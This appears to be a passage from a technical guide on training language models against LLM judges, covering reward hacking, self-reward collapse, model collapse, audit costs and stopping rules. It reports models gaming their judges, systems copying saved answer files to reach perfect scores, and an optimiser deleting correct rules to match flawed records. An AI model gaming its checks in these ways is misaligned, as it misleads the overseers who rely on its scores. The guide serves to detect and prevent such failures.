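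| Source of the reward | Answers that the judge accepts | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Answer key | – | 61% → 65% |

None of the 12 pairings of model and judge gained more than four points of accuracy on held-out problems at any stage. In the worst pairing, the judge ended up accepting nearly every answer while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. The errors that judges missed could be quite ordinary. For example, the 7B judge gave a score of 0.82 out of 1 to a solution that was correct until its last line, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Better judges did less harm, but even the 7B judge accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training.

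A team could easily miss this by looking at accuracy on the model's own training samples, which rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, by up to 24 points. In the four pairings Wang checked, it rose mostly because the random samples had converged on the answer that was already the model's most likely one, and that answer was correct about as often as before.

These were very small models, and the judges were weak too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the same pattern with larger models on general requests. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge, trained Qwen judges of up to 14 billion parameters on its labels, and then used those judges to train three chat models. When the Qwen judges gave scores without reasoning first, the rewards they gave kept rising while the gold judge's began to fall.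 Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test did not predict which judges would be safe to use in training. The test of 300 labelled responses described earlier is still necessary, but a judge that passes it may fail once a model is trained to maximise its scores.

The same thing can happen without training a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running software that automatically rewrote prompts and kept the versions a judge scored best. The pass rate on one measure of how well a system explained its decisions rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but only because the system had started using terms the judge scored highly. It had not become better at finding defects.

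### Majority votes, answer keys and proofs

A model can also grade itself by voting. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a method called Self-Rewarded Training, in which the model answers a question several times and each answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. This works while the most common answer is usually right. But if a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, training will push the wrong answer towards 100%, and the reward will keep rising as it does. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the model converges on its most likely answer whether or not that answer is correct.

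Models rewarded for agreement among their own answers can also learn to repeat the same answer whether or not it is correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that answered "0" to a question about a sugar solution and another about a spinning wheel. Its working contained the correct answers, but all its attempts ended in 0, so they all earned full reward. In a test in *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of the majority answers rose briefly and then collapsed to zero. Researchers have since proposed ways to detect or slow the collapse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that these methods reduce the problem but still base the reward on the model's own answers. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unclear when such training works.

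Self-training is much safer when something other than a model's judgement determines which outputs are correct. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) places STaR at the start of this line of work. STaR had a model write out its reasoning, then trained it on the attempts that reached the known answer. The model produced its own training data but didn't decide which of it was correct. Tests can check computer programs in the same way, and a proof checker can check formal mathematics, since it rejects any proof with an invalid step.

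Wang's last row is the most direct comparison because it replaces the judge with the answer key and keeps everything else the same. With that change, the 1.5B model gained 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 held-out problems, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The 0.5B model gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. So the judge was the reason the larger model had not improved, but the smaller model might not have learned much in 150 steps from any reward.

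The model must not have access to the answer key. Some of Wahi's systems found saved answers in their working folders and copied them, scoring 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% for the same system when it couldn't see the files. Tests and proof checkers verify only what someone wrote down, so a program can pass its tests and still do the wrong thing. Most of what the running example's users ask for, such as advice or a clear summary, has no answer key.

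### Model collapse and the replies

Model collapse is the decline in a generative model's quality when each new version trains on data that earlier versions produced. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes early collapse, in which rare kinds of output disappear, from late collapse, in which the outputs shrink to a narrow range that no longer resembles the original data.

Rare outputs can disappear even if nobody selects against them. Suppose 2 of 10,000 original answers explain a legal term in a regional dialect, and each new model writes 10,000 answers that replace the old ones. Even if the model's probability of using the dialect exactly matches the dialect's frequency in its training data, there is a 14% chance that the dialect vanishes in the first round and a 47% chance that it has vanished by the fourth. Later models then have no examples to relearn it from.

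A judge that filters the data can speed this up. Suppose it slightly prefers bulleted answers, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a bulleted answer by 1.5. A model that starts with bullets in half its answers will then use them in 84% after four rounds. This can happen even if no single label is badly wrong, since the judge might be choosing between two equally good answers each time.

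The main reply to fears of collapse is that developers rarely throw the original data away. *Position* (2025), which disputes the most pessimistic accounts, distinguishes replacing the old data in each round from adding to it. When data accumulates, the real share still shrinks towards zero, falling to a fifth after four rounds that each add as much data as the original set. But the two dialect answers remain in the data, and each new model no longer learns only from the flawed output of the previous one. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) both cite work in which accumulating data reduced or prevented collapse. Adding new real data every round also helped.

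Not everyone accepts that accumulation is enough. *Context Collapse* cites a proof of "strong" model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Position* argues that such results don't prove collapse is inevitable unless real data keeps some minimum share, because keeping that share is sufficient to avoid collapse but not necessary. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Most people fear that a model will get worse from round to round, but a model that only stops improving has also collapsed in the strong sense.

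Total collapse is fairly unlikely for the team in the running example, because its prompts come from real users, it has human labels, and it runs only a few rounds. Most of this research also concerns models that learn to imitate their data, and preference training works differently. Losing variety is more plausible. As a precaution, the team can keep every round's human-written answers and human labels, which requires little more than storage and some extra training time.

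### Failures that never reach an annotator

A judge that doesn't recognise a failure is unlikely to report uncertainty about it, so the pair is unlikely to be escalated to a person. Suppose 5% of the successor's answers invent a source, another 1% give out-of-date safety advice, and the judge confidently passes both. Out of 10,000 pairs, about 500 will have invented sources and 100 will have out-of-date advice, but the 2,000 pairs in the queue may include none of them. If the weakness profile was built from the judge's scores, it won't list these failures either.

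The 200 labels on random prompts, by contrast, cover pairs that the judge did not select. A failure present in 5% of outputs will appear about 10 times. A failure present in 1% has a 13% chance of not appearing in the sample, as calculated earlier, and a further 27% chance of appearing only once, when the team might dismiss it as a fluke. If annotators notice the failure only half the time, the chance of missing it rises to 37%.

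Repeating the sample every round helps a great deal, provided annotators' notes carry over. After four rounds, or 800 labels, the chance that a failure affecting 1% of outputs has never appeared in the sample is about 0.03%. For a failure affecting 0.1% of outputs, it is still 45%. If the judge rewards the failure, it will probably become more common over time and so easier to find, but by then the team will have trained on it for several rounds.

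The best evidence that judges have such blind spots comes from Wahi's field report, in which a judge and human experts rated computer code from 1 to 5. One program would eventually have crashed because it kept using up memory, yet the judge gave its robustness 4, while the expert gave it 1. The judge also gave 4 to a program that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised its error handling as defensive. A second look would not have helped in that case, because the judge had seen the fault and mistaken it for a strength.

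Nor did explaining the problem to the judge. Over four revisions, Wahi tightened the scoring instructions and added rules for known kinds of defect, and exact agreement with the reference scores went from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. (These figures are rougher than they look, because a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 codebases after calibration on the experts' scores for the rest.)

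A loop can also remove the evidence that would have exposed an error. In one of Wahi's contract-review systems, a software bug had recorded some faulty contracts as acceptable. The system correctly flagged their missing tax clauses, but these flags counted as mistakes because they contradicted the records, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the system's instructions. After that, the system's output matched the records, and a reviewer who checked only disagreements would have missed the error.

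### What each check catches

The table shows the cost of five checks for one round of the running example, assuming each human label costs 93 cents, as in the pronoun task. Labels that compare two full responses would probably cost more.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled test set kept out of selection | A judge's score that rises without real improvement | Small changes and rare failures | 500 labels, $465 |
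| Random audit samples | Confident errors and failures outside the queue | Very rare failures, and any that annotators overlook | 500 labels, $465 |
| Separate judge for reporting | Errors peculiar to the training judge | Errors that both judges make | About $10 for 10,000 verdicts |
| Fresh labels on current outputs | Errors that appear only after the model changes | Failures outside the labelled pairs | 2,000 labels, $1,860 |
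| Stopping rule | Growing divergence between judge and people | Errors that the judge and people share | No extra labels, but possibly a lost round |

A test set held out from selection is only useful if it is large enough. Wahi's biggest suite had 81 cases for tuning and 19 held out. One round of tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases, which suggests that the gain was real. Most of the other suites had only four to eight held-out cases, so a single case could move the result by 12 to 25 points. The code judge reached 80% agreement on the 15 codebases used for tuning but 51.9% on all 54, which shows the danger of tuning and measuring on the same items.

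In the running example, the team can't label this test set once and reuse it, because each round's model writes new responses that people have to label. The team should draw 500 new prompts each round. After measuring a round, it can add those labels to the next round's training data, which recovers part of the labelling cost.

The 300 audit labels and the 200 labels for unknown failures both need to be collected again, because a judge that was wrong on 5% of the deployed model's confident pairs may be wrong on many more once the new model has learned to produce what the judge rates highly. Wahi adds a check for leaks that takes almost no extra work: plant a "canary" case that no system could pass legitimately, and investigate if one does.

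A separate judge costs so little to run that a team has little reason to go without one, but its scores alone are weak evidence. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, a separate gold judge exposed the fall in quality when models were trained against judges that don't reason. But models trained against reasoning judges learned to produce outputs that earned undeserved high scores from the gold judge and other model judges. The team should also use the same judge throughout to report results. In self-rewarding training the judge changes every round, so a higher score may mean a better model or a more lenient judge. *What Is Missing* (2026) hypothesizes that a fixed judge may also make training more stable.

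Developers can look for a judge's weaknesses before a round begins. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied which known flaws in a judge a model exploits in training, to help developers screen judges in advance. The experiments took about 242 GPU hours, so most teams that can afford to train a model should be able to afford a smaller screen.

### Fresh labels on the new model's outputs

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether new labels repair a reward model that training has exploited. The researchers ran four rounds with a small language model. In each round, the latest version of the model wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a seven-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised the language model against it. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight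 times.

Fresh labels helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at large distances. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round but never closed, and most methods gained little after the third round.

Two of their findings affect how a team should organise its rounds. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a mixed sample of the same size. It was also safest to start each round from the original model, with the improved reward model, instead of continuing from the last round's model. When they continued from a model that had exploited its reward model, it often failed to recover even with better labels. Restarting gives up some potential progress, but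 it prevents one bad round from spoiling the later ones.

The labels came from a gold model, which is more consistent than people, but the result is still good evidence for Meta's practice of collecting fresh preferences before each round of tuning. This practice is also the most expensive check in the table. A team can reduce the cost by using its escalated pairs as fresh preferences, as the running example does, since they already compare current outputs.

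### When to stop

The simplest warning sign is a growing gap between the judge's verdicts and people's. Suppose that after each round, both the judge and people compare the new model with the original deployed one on 500 random prompts and choose the winners.

| Round | New model's win rate, judge | New model's win rate, people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 55% | 1 point |
| 2 | 61% | 57% | 4 points |
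| 3 | 67% | 56% | 11 points |
| 4 | 73% | 53% | 20 points |

If the judge and people disagree on a quarter of the pairs, each gap has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, and the change in the gap between two rounds has a margin of about six points. The three-point increase in round 2 could be chance. The ten-point increase by round 3 is too large to be chance, so the team should stop, return to the model from round 2 and repair the judge. The team could not have decided this from the human win rates alone, because even the fall from 57% to 53% is within the margin of error.

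A gap that stays the same is less worrying because a constant bias cancels when the team compares rounds. The gap can also grow without the model getting worse, since even random errors in a judge make its score rise faster than true quality. A sensible rule is therefore to stop when the gap has grown by more than its margin of error and the human win rate has stopped rising. The team should write this rule down before the first round, when nobody has a promising model to defend.

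Developers often limit training with a penalty on KL divergence instead. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping early, and didn't improve it at any given distance from the starting model. They caution that this may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, a team using a penalty still has to decide how far to train.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended that work by asking how the safe distance depends on the number of labels. Their answer is that

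achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. When K is small, more labels add nothing. When M is small, letting the model move further adds nothing and risks making it worse. The limit should therefore grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gain depends on the number of labels, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Their formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the square root in the formula is less certain than the slow growth in the gain. Under the formula, going from 2,000 labels to 20,000 would raise the best gain by only 14%. But Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find the best stopping point for each reward model. A real team has no gold reward,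 so it can find that point only by paying people to label the model's outputs during training.

Three rounds like the one in the running example would need 9,000 human labels, or about $8,400. If the team can afford only 3,000 labels, three rounds would leave 1,000 for each, and the audits and measurement would use all of them. It would be better to run two rounds, with 500 training labels in each, than to run three or four without the random samples. The team needs those samples to check the judge independently, whereas the judge can supply more training labels itself, even if some are wrong.
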